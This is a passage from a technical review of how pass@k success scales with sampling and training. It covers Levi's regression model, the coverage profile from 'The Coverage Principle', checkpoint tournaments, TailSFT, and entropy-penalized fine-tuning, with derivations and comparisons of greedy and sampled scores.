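Levi's results depend on the following assumptions.

- The features don't change during training, and the mean target is exactly linear in them.
- The features have mean zero and power-law variances. The detailed derivation also makes them Gaussian.
- The precision is independent of the features, and the share of instances with precision below t falls as t^(β/2) near zero. The rest of the Gamma distribution is there for convenience.
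- Targets are Gaussian around their mean, and the learner sees one per training example.
- β is above 2, so that the label noise has finite variance.
- The learner uses least squares with little or no ridge penalty.
- The offset B has mean zero, tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and a variance proportional to the held-out error. It is independent of the precision.
- The tolerance δ is small enough for the formula for p to hold. Levi requires this only for precisions in a bounded range.
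- The k draws are independent once the instance and the training set are fixed, and the verifier makes no mistakes.
- The effective exponent comes from a range of large k in which one of the two power laws dominates.

The model requires β > 2, but the exponents measured on language models in the previous section were about 0.2 to 0.4. If β itself were that low, the labels would have no finite mean or variance. Averaging more of them wouldn't bring the estimate closer to the truth, so least squares would fail to learn. The model can still produce a low measured exponent through γ(n), which would mean that those language models were undertrained for their tasks and that more data should steepen their curves.

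### Very precise instances

The restriction to a bounded range of precisions turns out to matter. The following calculation is this reference's own.

At a fixed precision τ, all k draws are likely to miss if the offset exceeds about √(2σ²·ln k/τ). A Gaussian offset with variance V exceeds this threshold with probability of about k^(−σ²/(τV)). The exponent is proportional to 1/V, as in Levi's theorem, but it also shrinks as τ grows. With V = 0.05σ², instances with τ = 1 contribute a power law with exponent 20, and instances with τ = 10 contribute one with exponent 2.

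Levi's proof stops at some highest precision, which then determines γ(n). The Gamma distribution has no highest precision. When β = 3, about one instance in 6,000 has a precision above 10, and a few go much higher. The frequency of precision τ falls roughly as e^(−τ), so such instances contribute about

exp(−τ − σ²·ln k/(τV))

to the failure rate. This is largest at τ = σ√(ln k/V), where it equals

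exp(−2σ√(ln k/V))

Because it depends on the square root of ln k, this term falls more slowly than any power of k. However small V is, it eventually overtakes k^(−β). Setting the two equal puts the crossover near

ln k = 4σ²/(β²V)

The effective exponent therefore levels off at β only over a range of k. For any fixed amount of training, it eventually falls toward zero as k grows. The range widens quickly with training, because halving V squares the value of k at the crossover. The table shows this for β = 3 and n well above d. Attempts are in units of ck, and the values are rough because the calculation ignores constant factors.

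| n/d | V/σ² | Crossover (ck) | Failure rate at the crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 9 | 1 in 10³ |
| 20 | 0.1 | 85 | 1 in 10⁶ |
| 40 | 0.05 | 7,000 | 1 in 10¹² |
| 80 | 0.025 | 50 million | 1 in 10²³ |

Including the constants moves the crossover for n = 40d from 7,000 to somewhat above 20,000. The formula for p also changes at high precision, because δ is no longer small compared with the spread of the targets. The correction is minor at the crossover if δ is well below σ, and it doesn't change the leading behavior at larger k.

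For a well-trained model, none of this can be observed in practice, because a failure rate of one in 10¹² is too small to measure. Any curve an evaluator could plot would show a steady exponent of β. For a poorly trained model, the term from precise instances dominates almost from the start. Its slope at a given k is about σ/√(V·ln k), which grows as the square root of n, so doubling the training data raises the exponent by about 40%, whereas Levi's γ(n) would double. The slope also drifts downward as k grows, so Kazdan and colleagues' warning about extending a slope beyond its measured range is especially relevant here.

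Levi's theorem would hold if precisions had a maximum, τ_max, but the model as defined has none. With one, γ(n) would equal σ²/(τ_max·V), and once γ(n) exceeded β, the exponent would level off at β for all large k. Many real tasks may have such a maximum, because some scatter in the targets always remains.

### Drawing targets or drawing outputs

In Levi's model, the output is fixed and the standard changes with each attempt, whereas a language model produces k different outputs and a verifier checks each against a fixed standard. Levi argues that this difference affects only constant factors, not the exponent.

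The argument assumes that each attempt is the prediction plus random noise, with the same noise distribution for every instance. An attempt then succeeds with probability 2δ times the noise density at the gap the noise has to cover. Levi uses the gap between the prediction and the instance's mean target. But in this model the reference answer is itself a random draw around that mean, and on a low-precision instance it can be very far from the mean.

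This reference's own calculation uses the gap to the drawn target instead. Let the prediction equal the mean target, and let the model's noise be Gaussian with variance v. If the reference answer lies at distance g from the prediction, the success probability is proportional to exp(−g²/(2v)), so k attempts reach only as far as g ≈ √(2v·ln k). The distances follow the heavy-tailed t-distribution, in which the share beyond g falls as g^(−β). The failure rate therefore falls only as

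(ln k)^(−β/2)

With β = 3, δ = 0.1σ and v = σ², the failure rate is about 3.5% at k = 1,000, 1% at k = 1 million and 0.5% at k = 1 billion. When the evaluator draws targets instead, the failure rate is already 0.001% at k = 1,000.

Other choices of noise and target give different laws. The last three rows of the table are this reference's own calculations and omit slowly varying factors.

| What varies between attempts | What counts as correct | Failure rate at large k |
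|---|---|---|
| The target, with an exact prediction | Landing near the prediction | k^(−β) |
| The output, with variance v on every instance | Landing near one drawn target | (ln k)^(−β/2) |
| The output, with variance v on every instance | Landing near the mean target | k^(−v/V) |
| The output, with the same distribution as the instance's targets | Landing near one drawn target | 1/k, if β > 1 |

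In the third row, the exponent is proportional to 1/V and never levels off. In the last row, the exponent is 1 for every β, even though the model has learned each instance's distribution perfectly. This is because a reference answer is sometimes an unusual draw, which a model that matches the distribution rarely reproduces.

For language models, β therefore can't be treated as a ceiling fixed by the task. The exponent depends on how the model spreads its outputs and on where the correct answers lie relative to that spread, and training changes the spread. On a math problem with one correct number, the target doesn't vary, so there is no irreducible scatter to set a ceiling. Levi also expects the plateau to depend on the architecture and notes that a stronger model may in effect make a task simpler.

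The more general idea can carry over to language models, namely that some problems have a tiny p only because the model is undertrained, and that removing them steepens the pass@k curve. Schaeffer and colleagues' rule applies to any sampling procedure, so one can test this on a language model by measuring how the distribution of p near zero changes with n.

A rival model does sample outputs. Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, use Bayesian linear regression, which produces a Gaussian distribution of predictions instead of a single one. The model draws k predictions and a judge picks one. If the judge is perfect, it picks the draw closest to the true value. The expected squared error on an instance is then about

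(π·s²/k²) · exp(Δ²/s²)

where s² is the variance of the predictions and Δ is the gap between their mean and the truth. The closest of k draws lies at a distance proportional to 1/k, which gives the exponent of 2 after squaring. Halder and Pehlevan point out that the exponent doesn't depend on the amount of training data, which affects only s and Δ. Their measure is squared error and not the failure rate, so the 2 isn't directly comparable with β.

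Their conclusion also depends on enough data. Averaging over instances multiplies the error by 1/√(1 − 2V/s²), where V is now the variance of Δ, and this factor becomes infinite when V reaches s²/2. By this reference's calculation, the error beyond that point falls as k^(−s²/V), with an exponent below 2. More training lowers V and raises the exponent until it reaches 2. So the exponent can also rise with training and then level off when the model samples its own outputs, though here the ceiling comes from the geometry of the closest draw and not from scattered targets.

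Halder and Pehlevan also tried judges of different quality on Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to GSM8K problems. With a weak judge, the error was lowest at a finite k and then rose. With a strong judge that checks each reasoning step, the error fell roughly as a power of k, but the exponent differed from 2. They treat these experiments as qualitative support only.

### Dividing a budget between training and attempts

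Levi uses the two-tail law to ask how to spend a fixed budget. Each training example costs c_n and each attempt costs c_k, so the budget is n·c_n + k·c_k. The goal is to minimize

R × held-out error + failure rate at k

where R says how much the held-out error matters in its own right. At the best split, the last dollar spent on training lowers this total by as much as the last dollar spent on attempts. If the error is P/n and the failure rate is A·k^(−b) with a constant exponent b, that means

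R·P/(c_n·n²) = b·A/(c_k·k^(b+1))

(Levi's text at one point gives the power of k as b + 2, but the paper's equation has b + 1, which is what differentiating k^(−b) gives.)

While the exponent is still rising with n, training lowers the failure rate by an extra amount equal to the failure rate times ln k times the rise in the exponent. At k = 1,000, raising the exponent from 1.0 to 1.1 halves the failure rate, the same effect as doubling the attempts. At k = 10, the same rise lowers it by only 21%. A developer who plans to use many attempts therefore gains more from training that raises the exponent.

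Levi condenses this into a rule to train until the exponent is close to β, then put the remaining budget into attempts. That is right if only the failure rate matters (R = 0), because more training barely reduces failures once the exponent has stopped rising. If held-out error matters too, the best split under the equation can instead put most of the budget into training. Suppose each example or attempt uses one unit of a 1,000-unit budget, and R·P and A both equal 1. With an exponent of 1, the best split is 500 examples and 500 attempts. With an exponent of 3, it is 959 examples and 41 attempts, because 41 attempts already make failures negligible. Raising the budget a hundredfold then raises the best number of attempts only about tenfold, to 415, and nearly all of the increase goes to training.

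The cost c_k has to be the cost of one attempt times the expected number of problems, because developers pay for training once but for attempts on every problem that users submit. A model that will handle a million problems should get more training and fewer attempts per problem than one that will handle a hundred.

Halder and Pehlevan find a similar trade-off in their model. With a perfect judge and plenty of data, doubling the number of attempts, k, divides the squared error by four, while doubling the training-set size, n, changes only a constant that is already close to its minimum. At n = 10,000, with the noise, prior and number of features from their simulations, their formula implies that doubling n lowers the error by about 3%. The advantage of extra attempts shrinks as the noise grows, so training data matters relatively more on harder tasks.

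## What theory says about cross-entropy and success in k attempts

Levi's model is a linear regression, linked to language models by analogy. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) directly study models that assign probabilities to text and learn by minimizing cross-entropy. (This is not the Chen behind the pass@k estimator.) They argue that lower cross-entropy often fails to predict success in k attempts because success depends on another property of the same probabilities, which they call the coverage profile.

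### The coverage profile

Let P(y|x) be the probability that the source of the training data gives response y to prompt x, and let Q(y|x) be the trained model's probability for the same response. For a chosen factor M,

profile at M = Pr[ P(y|x) / Q(y|x) ≥ M ]

where x is a random prompt and y is a random response from the data source. This is the share of reference responses to which the model gives 1/M of their true probability or less, so lower is better. (The paper uses N for both M and the number of attempts.)

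Cross-entropy over whole responses is the average of −ln Q. Subtracting the entropy of the data source, which doesn't depend on the model, leaves the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(P/Q). The profile is the probability that this log ratio is at least ln M, so two models with the same KL divergence can have very different profiles.

Suppose only the reference responses are correct. Model A matches the data source exactly on 98% of prompts, but on the other 2% it gives each reference response e^(−100) times its true probability. Model B gives every reference response e^(−2) times its true probability, or 13.5% of it, and puts the remaining probability on wrong answers.

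| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 2 nats | 2 nats |
| Profile at M = 5 | 2% | 100% |
| Profile at M = 1,000 | 2% | 0% |
| Pass@1 | 98% | 14% |
| Pass@100 | 98% | over 99.99% |

Their cross-entropy is the same, but A is far better with one attempt and B is better with a hundred.

### Why best-of-k sampling needs a good profile

Best-of-k sampling draws k responses and returns the one with the highest reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, its success rate is pass@k.

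If all the reference responses to a prompt are correct and the model gives each at least 1/M of its probability under the reference, each attempt succeeds with probability at least 1/M, so k attempts all fail with probability at most e^(−k/M). Chen and colleagues use a more general result that allows for some badly underweighted responses. If the profile at M is at most 1/2 and k is at least 2M·ln(1/ε), best-of-k falls short of the reference's success rate by at most the profile plus ε. For example, with a profile of 5% at M = 100 and ε = 1%, 922 attempts are enough to come within 6 percentage points of the reference.

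The converse is weaker, because a bad profile implies only that the model fails on some task, which may not be the one a developer cares about. For any model, Chen and colleagues construct a task where the correct responses are exactly those whose probability under the model is at most 1/(2k) of their probability under the reference. If these responses have total probability u under the reference, the model produces one with probability at most u/(2k) in a single attempt and at most u/2 in k attempts.

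Suppose the reference reaches the correct number by a million equally likely derivations, and the model can produce only a thousand of them. The profile is 99.9% at every M, even though all of the model's attempts are correct. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and define a less demanding profile that compares only the probabilities of final answers.

The training data also have to contain good answers. If the data source is right 10% of the time, keeping only its correct responses multiplies their probabilities by ten. The profile for correct responses at M is then at most ten times the profile for the data at M/10. If the profile for the data is 0.5% at M = 100, the profile for correct responses is therefore guaranteed only to be at most 5% at M = 1,000. When correct answers are rarer in the data, the guarantee requires more attempts and allows a larger shortfall.

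### What the KL divergence guarantees

A low divergence does limit the profile. For M above e,

profile at M ≤ KL / (ln M − 1)

This follows from writing the divergence as the sum over responses of P·ln(P/Q) − P + Q. The −P and +Q terms cancel in the sum and make every summand non-negative. A response with P/Q ≥ M contributes at least P·(ln M − 1), so the divergence is at least the profile times (ln M − 1).

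At M = 1,000, a divergence of 2 nats guarantees a profile of at most 2/5.91, or 0.34. A divergence of 20 nats gives a limit of 3.4, which is uninformative because a profile can't exceed 1. No general bound can be much tighter, since Chen and colleagues give pairs of distributions that nearly reach this one. With 2 nats and M = 1,000, their construction has a profile of at least 0.31.

The bound is useless for long answers because the number of attempts it requires grows exponentially with answer length. The log ratio of a response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so small errors accumulate. If a model's loss is 0.01 nats per token above the lowest possible value, the divergence is 2 nats for a 200-token answer and 20 nats for a 2,000-token answer. For the bound to guarantee a profile of 10%, M must be about 1.3 billion for the shorter answer and about 10^87 for the longer one.

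Chen and colleagues show that the divergence can grow this way while the profile stays small. They use two prompts and a family of models with one adjustable parameter. All the models behave identically on the common prompt. On the rare prompt, which makes up a share 1/(2n) of the data, the parameter sets a bias shared by all H tokens of the response. At least half the time, none of the n training examples contains the rare prompt, so the learner has to guess the bias. The divergence from a wrong guess adds up over the H tokens. For at least one possible true model, the total is H/(4n) or more with probability at least 1/4. With n = 100 and H = 2,000, that is 5 nats. The profile still can't exceed 0.5%, because the learner can be wrong only on the rare prompt.

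### An infinite divergence with a small profile

An even simpler example is a Bernoulli distribution, with one prompt and two possible responses, "yes" with a small probability q and "no" otherwise. Maximum likelihood, which means choosing the model with the lowest cross-entropy on the training data, sets the model's probability of "yes" to the frequency of "yes" in the n training examples.

With q = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the data have a 37% chance of containing no "yes". The model then gives "yes" a probability of zero, and the divergence is infinite. This can happen for any finite n, so the expected divergence is always infinite.

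The profile behaves much better:

- If n is well above 1/q, the data almost certainly contain enough "yes" examples for the model's estimate to be at least q/2. No response is then underweighted by more than a factor of 2.
- If n is smaller, the model may miss "yes" entirely, but the profile is then at most q, which is itself no more than about 1/n.

In both cases the profile is at most a constant times ln(1/δ)/n, with probability at least 1 − δ. By this reference's own calculation, datasets with no "yes" contribute q(1 − q)^n, or at most about 0.37/n for any q, to the expected profile.

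A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so a real language model's divergence is finite. But a few responses that the model never learned from the training data can still dominate the average. Chen and colleagues call this problem missing mass.

### The main theorem

The theorem extends this pattern to general classes of models. It measures the richness of a class by its covering number G(α), the smallest number of representative models such that every model in the class agrees with one of them to within a factor of e^α on every response. If the true distribution P belongs to the class and M is at least 8, then with probability at least 1 − δ the maximum-likelihood model satisfies

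profile at M ≲ (1/ln M) · min over ε of [ ln G(ε)/n + ε ] + [ ln G(c·ln M) + ln(1/δ) ] / n

where c is a fixed constant and ≲ hides another one.

The first part, the fine term, counts models at a high resolution, with ε typically a small power of 1/n. Standard bounds on the divergence do the same, but they also multiply the result by the largest possible log ratio between P and a model, which can be proportional to answer length. The fine term doesn't have this factor, and it is divided by ln M.

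The second part, the coarse term, covers missing mass. It isn't divided by ln M, but it needs far fewer representatives because two models count as the same unless their probabilities differ by a factor of about M^c.

The proof compares each model's likelihood on the training data with that of P:

1. If a model has a large profile, a similar share of the training examples will be ones that it underweights by a factor of nearly M. Showing this requires only counting examples, so a coarse grid of models is enough.
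2. Each such example costs the model about ln M nats relative to P.
3. The model can win some of this back by giving other training examples more probability than P does. Such gains come from fitting chance patterns in the sample, and they total at most about n times the minimum in the fine term.
4. The maximum-likelihood model fits the training data at least as well as P, because P was one of the options. Its losses therefore can't exceed its gains, which limits its profile.

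For instance, a model with a 2% profile at M = 1,000 underweights about 200 of 10,000 training examples and loses at least 6.9 nats on each, or 1,380 nats in total. If chance gains can't exceed 300 nats, this model can't have the lowest training loss. The argument doesn't depend on how badly the model does on its worst response, so answer length doesn't enter directly.

For a class with d parameters, ln G(α) is at most about d·ln(C/α), where C is a constant that depends on the class. The table evaluates the resulting bound for d = 100 and C = 1,000. The entries omit the hidden constants and the ln(1/δ) term, so only the ratios between them are meaningful.

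| | n = 100,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| M = 10 | 1.4% | 0.15% |
| M = 1,000 | 0.76% | 0.080% |
| M = 1,000,000 | 0.56% | 0.058% |

Ten times as much data lowers the bound almost tenfold. Raising M from 10 to a million lowers it by only about 60%, because the coarse term dominates in such a simple class. For linear models like those in the next subsection, C is proportional to answer length. Making answers ten times longer raises the entry for M = 1,000 and n = 100,000 by about a third, but can raise the divergence tenfold.

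In richer classes the fine term dominates. The bound then falls more slowly with n, for example as n^(−1/2), and is proportional to 1/ln M, so raising M from 1,000 to a million halves it. That is still a weak guarantee, since Levi's typical fit to language models implies that the same thousandfold increase in attempts cuts the failure rate by a factor of 11. Chen and colleagues prove that the fine term shrinks as a power of M instead for convex classes, such as mixtures of fixed models, but neural networks don't form a convex class.

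More data lowers this bound by a similar proportion at every M, while in Levi's model more data also steepens the curve. The theorem is consistent with Levi's model because an upper bound on the profile can't determine the effective exponent of the failure rate.

### Stochastic gradient descent and gradient normalization

Developers train models with variants of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the parameters a little after each example or small batch, rather than computing the maximum-likelihood model exactly. Chen and colleagues analyze a single pass of SGD for linear models, in which the logits are a linear function of fixed features.

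On some data, the profile under plain SGD stays above a constant times H/(n·ln M) for any constant step size, where H is the answer length, so answers ten times longer can require ten times as many examples. This happens because some prompts have gradients that grow with H and require small steps, while others have small gradients and require large steps.

Gradient normalization divides each batch's gradient by the gradient's magnitude plus a small constant. Chen and colleagues prove that this removes the direct dependence on H and leaves a dependence on what they call the inherent variance, which measures how unpredictable the tokens are. The inherent variance can be much smaller than H if most tokens are nearly certain given the text before them. Adam, a common optimizer for training language models, rescales gradients in a related way, and they conjecture that it has a similar benefit.

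### Graph-reasoning experiments

To test these ideas, Chen and colleagues needed a task on which they knew P exactly. They trained small GPT-2-style transformers to find paths through layered graphs. The prompt lists the edges, a source and a target, and the response lists the nodes on a path.

In the first experiment there are eight layers of four nodes between source and target. Six layers have one node that leads onward, and two layers have two such nodes, one even-numbered and one odd-numbered. That makes four valid paths, of which the reference picks one:

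- On 90% of prompts, it picks the node whose parity matches the layer's number.
- On the other 10%, it picks the node with the opposite parity.

The prompt reveals which rule applies only through the combined parity of half the nodes in the graph, which is too hard for the model to learn. After the model had trained on a mixture that used both rules equally often, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on the 90/10 mixture for 50,000 steps, with fresh examples in every batch.

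The divergence fell steadily throughout, but the profile improved only until partway through and then got worse. The examples were always fresh, so this wasn't overfitting from repeated data.

A calculation original to this report shows how this can happen. Suppose the model has learned everything except which rule applies, and splits its probability between the two candidate paths.

| Split between common and rare rule | KL divergence (nats) | Profile at M = 4 | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@8 | Pass@12 |
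|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.69 | 0% | 50% | 93.8% | 99.6% | 99.98% |
| 90/10 | 0.33 | 10% | 82% | 93.4% | 95.7% | 97.2% |

Cross-entropy is lower with the 90/10 split because that split matches the data on average. Single-attempt success also rises, and greedy decoding would score 90%. But the rare rule now gets so little probability that eight attempts often miss it.

The conference version of *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) plots pass@4, pass@8 and pass@12 for many checkpoints (saved copies of the model) against the divergence and against the profile at M = 2, 4 and 5.7. The two measures predict pass@4 about equally well, but the profile predicts better at larger k. This agrees with the table, where the two splits are nearly tied at k = 4.

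The setup of the comparison favored the profile. The reference gives exactly one path per prompt, and only that path counts as correct, so P is 1 and the profile at M is the share of prompts with p at or below 1/M. As the difficulty distributions showed earlier, that share roughly determines the failure rate at k = M. The experiment therefore doesn't test how well the profile predicts success when many different responses are correct.

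The second experiment used path lengths of 8, 16 and 24 intermediate layers. Only one path was valid on 94% of prompts. On another 5%, half the layers offered two choices, and the reference followed a parity rule that the model couldn't learn from its data. The remaining 1% had 16 equally likely correct paths. Over 16 training runs per length, the median divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to length, but the profile at M = 16 didn't depend on length.

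One would expect this pattern from a model that guesses evenly on the hard 5% of prompts. On those prompts, it divides its probability among 16, 256 or 4,096 paths. By this reference's calculation, the hard prompts then add 0.14, 0.28 or 0.42 nats respectively to the average divergence, but they add 5% to the profile at M = 16 in all three cases.

### Choosing a checkpoint by tournament

Developers usually keep the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss. In the first graph experiment, that rule would pick one with a poor profile. Developers can't compute the profile on real text because P is unknown, so Chen and colleagues propose a tournament in which the checkpoints stand in for P:

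1. Take a set of reference responses and compute each checkpoint's probability for every response.
2. For each pair of checkpoints, find the share of responses to which the second gives at least M times the probability that the first does.
3. Record each checkpoint's worst result against any opponent, and choose the checkpoint whose worst result is lowest.

With the two splits in the table and M = 4, the 90/10 model underweights 10% of responses by more than a factor of 4 relative to the 50/50 model, because it gives the rare path 0.1 instead of 0.5. The 50/50 model underweights none by that much, since 0.9 is only 1.8 times 0.5. The tournament therefore selects the 50/50 model, while held-out loss selects the 90/10 model. At M = 1.5, the tournament would also select the 90/10 model, so M has to suit the planned number of attempts.

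The tournament needs neither sampling nor a verifier, and in the experiment it picked checkpoints with higher pass@k than the checkpoint with the lowest divergence. Its theoretical guarantee is loose. With M = 10,000, one version of the guarantee compares the winner's profile at a factor of a million with the best candidate's profile at a factor of 100, and adds an error of about 1%. Chen and colleagues describe a second tournament that removes this added error but requires samples from the models. Neither tournament can detect a weakness that all the checkpoints share.

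### How far the assumptions hold

The theorem assumes that the true distribution P belongs to the model class, which guarantees that the model with the lowest training loss fits the data at least as well as P. Without this assumption, more data may not help. Chen and colleagues construct a choice between two imperfect models. One is slightly wrong on common prompts but never underweights a response by much. The other is exactly right on common prompts but very wrong on a rare one. Maximum likelihood picks the second at least a quarter of the time, however large n is. The assumption also fails in the first graph experiment, so the profile could get worse there without contradicting the theorem.

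No language model represents the distribution of human text exactly, so this assumption is the biggest obstacle to applying the theorem to real training runs. Covering numbers are also a crude measure of a large neural network's capacity, and the bound may greatly overestimate the amount of data needed.

The requirement that the data cover the task is easier to defend for common kinds of mathematics and code than for problems whose solutions rarely appear in text. The theory also assumes that prompts have the same distribution in training and in use, but Chen and colleagues expect relaxing this assumption would only add a term for the mismatch.

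Finally, a developer can check the profile directly only in distillation, where a model learns from a teacher whose probabilities are available. Otherwise, the practical substitute is to measure pass@k, which requires sampling and a verifier.

### Extensions in 2026

*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) uses that substitute to design a fine-tuning method. Several of the team also wrote *The Coverage Principle*. Standard fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of example responses the model already produces easily, which does not improve the profile at a large M and can lower the probability of other correct responses. TailSFT skips the examples whose loss has fallen most since fine-tuning began and trains on the rest.

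On a similar graph task, standard fine-tuning had the lowest cross-entropy and the highest pass@1, but TailSFT and two other filtering methods had much higher pass@8. Part of that gap may come from tuning, because Malladi and colleagues chose each filtering method's setting by its pass@8. When they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3 on mathematics and code, TailSFT had higher pass@16 than standard fine-tuning in 15 of 18 combinations of training data and benchmark, by up to 16.8 percentage points. Its pass@1 was higher in some combinations and lower in others.

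The difference carried over to reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own attempts and training reinforces the ones that earn a reward. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model learns nothing from that problem, so pass@k at the start determines how many problems it can learn from. After fine-tuning on one code dataset, TailSFT had a lower pass@1 than the standard method on the programming benchmark MBPP+ (51.4% against 53.0%), but after reinforcement learning it had a higher one (73.5% against 69.6%). TailSFT finished with higher pass@1 in all five such comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.9 points.

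*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tests the same requirement by comparing versions of a model that start with different probabilities of producing a target quotation. When the starting probability was negligible and the model was rewarded only for full success, reinforcement learning failed to teach the behavior. This result supports the claim that later training needs some initial probability of success. The experiment doesn't test the theorem's separate claim that minimizing cross-entropy supplies that probability.

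*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) applies the idea to robots. It tracks how the range of successful actions and their reliability change during supervised training, and how both affect later training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out a limit of applying best-of-k analysis to reinforcement learning. Best-of-k always samples from the same model, but reinforcement learning changes the model, so it may lose the ability to produce correct responses that it could produce at the start.

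## Greedy and sampled scores measured on the same models

The hypothetical models in earlier sections show that a greedy score can miss a gain in the probability of correct answers, but not how often this happens in practice. Several studies from 2026 scored the same models in more than one way, using the greedy score, the average single-sample score (p averaged over the problems) and pass@k. The first two are both called pass@1.

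A greedy score and pass@k differ in both decoding method and number of attempts, so either could contribute to a gap between them. An average single-sample score helps separate the two effects because it differs from the greedy score only in decoding method and from pass@k only in number of attempts.

In *Entropy Regularization*, Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) construct an example in which the scores disagree. Every prompt has two correct answers and one wrong answer, and the training data show one of the correct answers, chosen at random. An "even" model gives each correct answer a probability of 1/2. A "memorizing" model gives 5/8 to one correct answer, 1/8 to the other and 1/4 to the wrong one. There is a memorizing model for every way of choosing the favored answers. If no training prompt repeats, the memorizing model that favors the answers in the training data has the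 lowest training loss.

| | Even model | Memorizing model |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss (nats) | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Held-out loss (nats) | 0.69 | 1.27 |
| Greedy score | 100% | 100% |
| Average single-sample score | 100% | 75% |
| Pass@10 | 100% | over 99.99% |

Only the held-out loss and the average single-sample score show that the memorizing model is worse. As a remedy, Dhanakshirur and colleagues add λ times the entropy of the model's predictions to the training loss. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability. It is 0.69 nats for the even model and 0.90 for the memorizing one, so in this example training favors the even model when λ is above about 1.1.

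### Fine-tuning with an entropy penalty

Dhanakshirur and colleagues tried the penalty on two open models, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K and on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH. They tested on 500 problems for GSM8K and 200 each for the other two. For the sampled scores, they drew eight samples per problem on GSM8K and four on the others, at temperature τ = 0.8. Each figure below is an average over three to five training runs, and λ = 0 is standard fine-tuning.

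| Benchmark | λ | Greedy score | Average single-sample score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0 | 49.1% | 38.3% |
| | 1 | 52.8% | 49.4% |
| | 8 | 58.2% | 57.3% |
| MBPP | 0 | 52.7% | 42.2% |
| | 1 | 57.1% | 52.4% |
| | 6 | 53.8% | 51.5% |
| MATH | 0 | 42.0% | 37.0% |
| | 1 | 45.8% | 41.8% |
| | 2 | 44.0% | 43.5% |
| | 4 | 47.2% | 45.0% |
| | 8 | 46.7% | 46.8% |

After standard fine-tuning, greedy decoding scores 5 to 11 points higher than sampling, but the gap nearly closes with a strong penalty. Greedy decoding did better at every λ on every benchmark, except on MATH at λ = 8, where sampling was ahead by less than 0.1 points. Dhanakshirur and colleagues state the result without this exception.

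Both scores rank the penalized models above the standard one. The best penalty on MATH is λ = 4 under greedy decoding and λ = 8 under sampling, and the two scores also order λ = 1 and λ = 2 differently. With 200 problems and three training runs, these differences in ranking could easily be noise.

The size of the improvement differs much more between greedy and sampled scores. The best penalty raises the greedy score by 9.0 points on GSM8K, 4.4 on MBPP and 5.2 on MATH. The corresponding gains in the sampled score are about twice as large, at 19.0, 10.1 and 9.8 points.

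### Better answers or a sharper distribution?

Dhanakshirur and colleagues expected larger gains under sampling, because the penalty removes probability from wrong answers that greedy decoding never produces. However, they point out a confound. Training that lowers entropy makes sampling at τ = 0.8 much like sampling from the original distribution at a lower temperature.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, each with two possible one-token answers, one right and one wrong. The right answer has probability 0.8 on 70 of the problems and 0.2 on the other 30. If training doubles every logit, those probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06.

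| | Before | After doubling the logits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy score | 70% | 70% |
| Average single-sample score at τ = 1 | 62% | 68% |
| Pass@10 at τ = 1 | 97% | 84% |

The average single-sample score rises by 6 points although the model's most likely answer to every problem is unchanged. Sampling the original model at τ = 0.5 would have given the same 68% without training. Pass@10 falls because the model now rarely outputs the right answer on the 30 harder problems.

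Multiplying all the logits by the same positive factor doesn't change which token ranks first, so this kind of sharpening can't raise a greedy score. Dhanakshirur and colleagues give that as one reason for using greedy scores in their main results.

Their numbers also give a rough limit on how much of the sampled gain sharpening could explain. A low enough temperature would bring the standard model's sampled score close to its greedy score. On MBPP, the sampled score would rise from 42.2% to about 52.7%, slightly above the best penalized model's 52.4% at τ = 0.8. Sharpening could therefore explain the whole sampled gain on MBPP, about 11 of the 19 points on GSM8K, and about 5 of the 10 on MATH. The limit is rough because an intermediate temperature can beat greedy decoding.

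The MBPP results at λ = 6 look most like pure sharpening, because the sampled score was 9 points higher than with standard fine-tuning and the greedy score only 1 point higher. At the best settings, however, greedy scores rose by 4 to 9 points, so the penalty also changed which answers the models preferred. Dhanakshirur and colleagues found that the gains largely disappeared when they trained on final answers without worked solutions, which suggests that the benefit depends on problems having many correct solutions.

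An evaluator could separate the two effects by sampling every model at several temperatures and comparing the models' best scores. The sampled gain is real for someone who always samples at τ = 0.8, whatever its cause, but it doesn't show that more attempts would help. Dhanakshirur and colleagues didn't measure pass@k, so their results don't show whether the penalty helps when a verifier picks from many samples.

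### Checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tested five public checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model from a reinforcement learning run that rewarded correct final answers. They tested each checkpoint on the same 200 GSM8K problems, with greedy decoding and with sampling at τ = 0.8. Because the training didn't minimize cross-entropy, the results can show how scores track training progress but not how a lower loss affects them.

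| Training step | Greedy score | Sampled score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 62.5% | 59.5% | 3.0 |
| 800 | 64.5% | 61.0% | 3.5 |
| 1,400 | 65.5% | 58.0% | 7.5 |
| 2,000 | 66.0% | 64.0% | 2.0 |
| 2,600 | 64.5% | 65.0% | −0.5 |

Bangera and Gupta report that greedy scores are about 3 points higher than sampled scores and that accuracy trends upward under both methods. The 3-point gap is an average, and the gap varies considerably between checkpoints. From the first checkpoint to the last, the greedy score rises by 2.0 points and the sampled score by 5.5. The checkpoint at step 1,400 ranks second under greedy decoding and last under sampling.

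With 200 problems, each greedy score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the table is too noisy to show either that the two methods rank the checkpoints differently or that they show the same trend. If reinforcement learning sharpened the distribution, sampled scores would also be expected to gain more than greedy ones. The average gap is far smaller than the 21 points Hou measured on a model of the same family and size before reinforcement learning, but Hou sampled at temperature 1, which lowers sampled scores.

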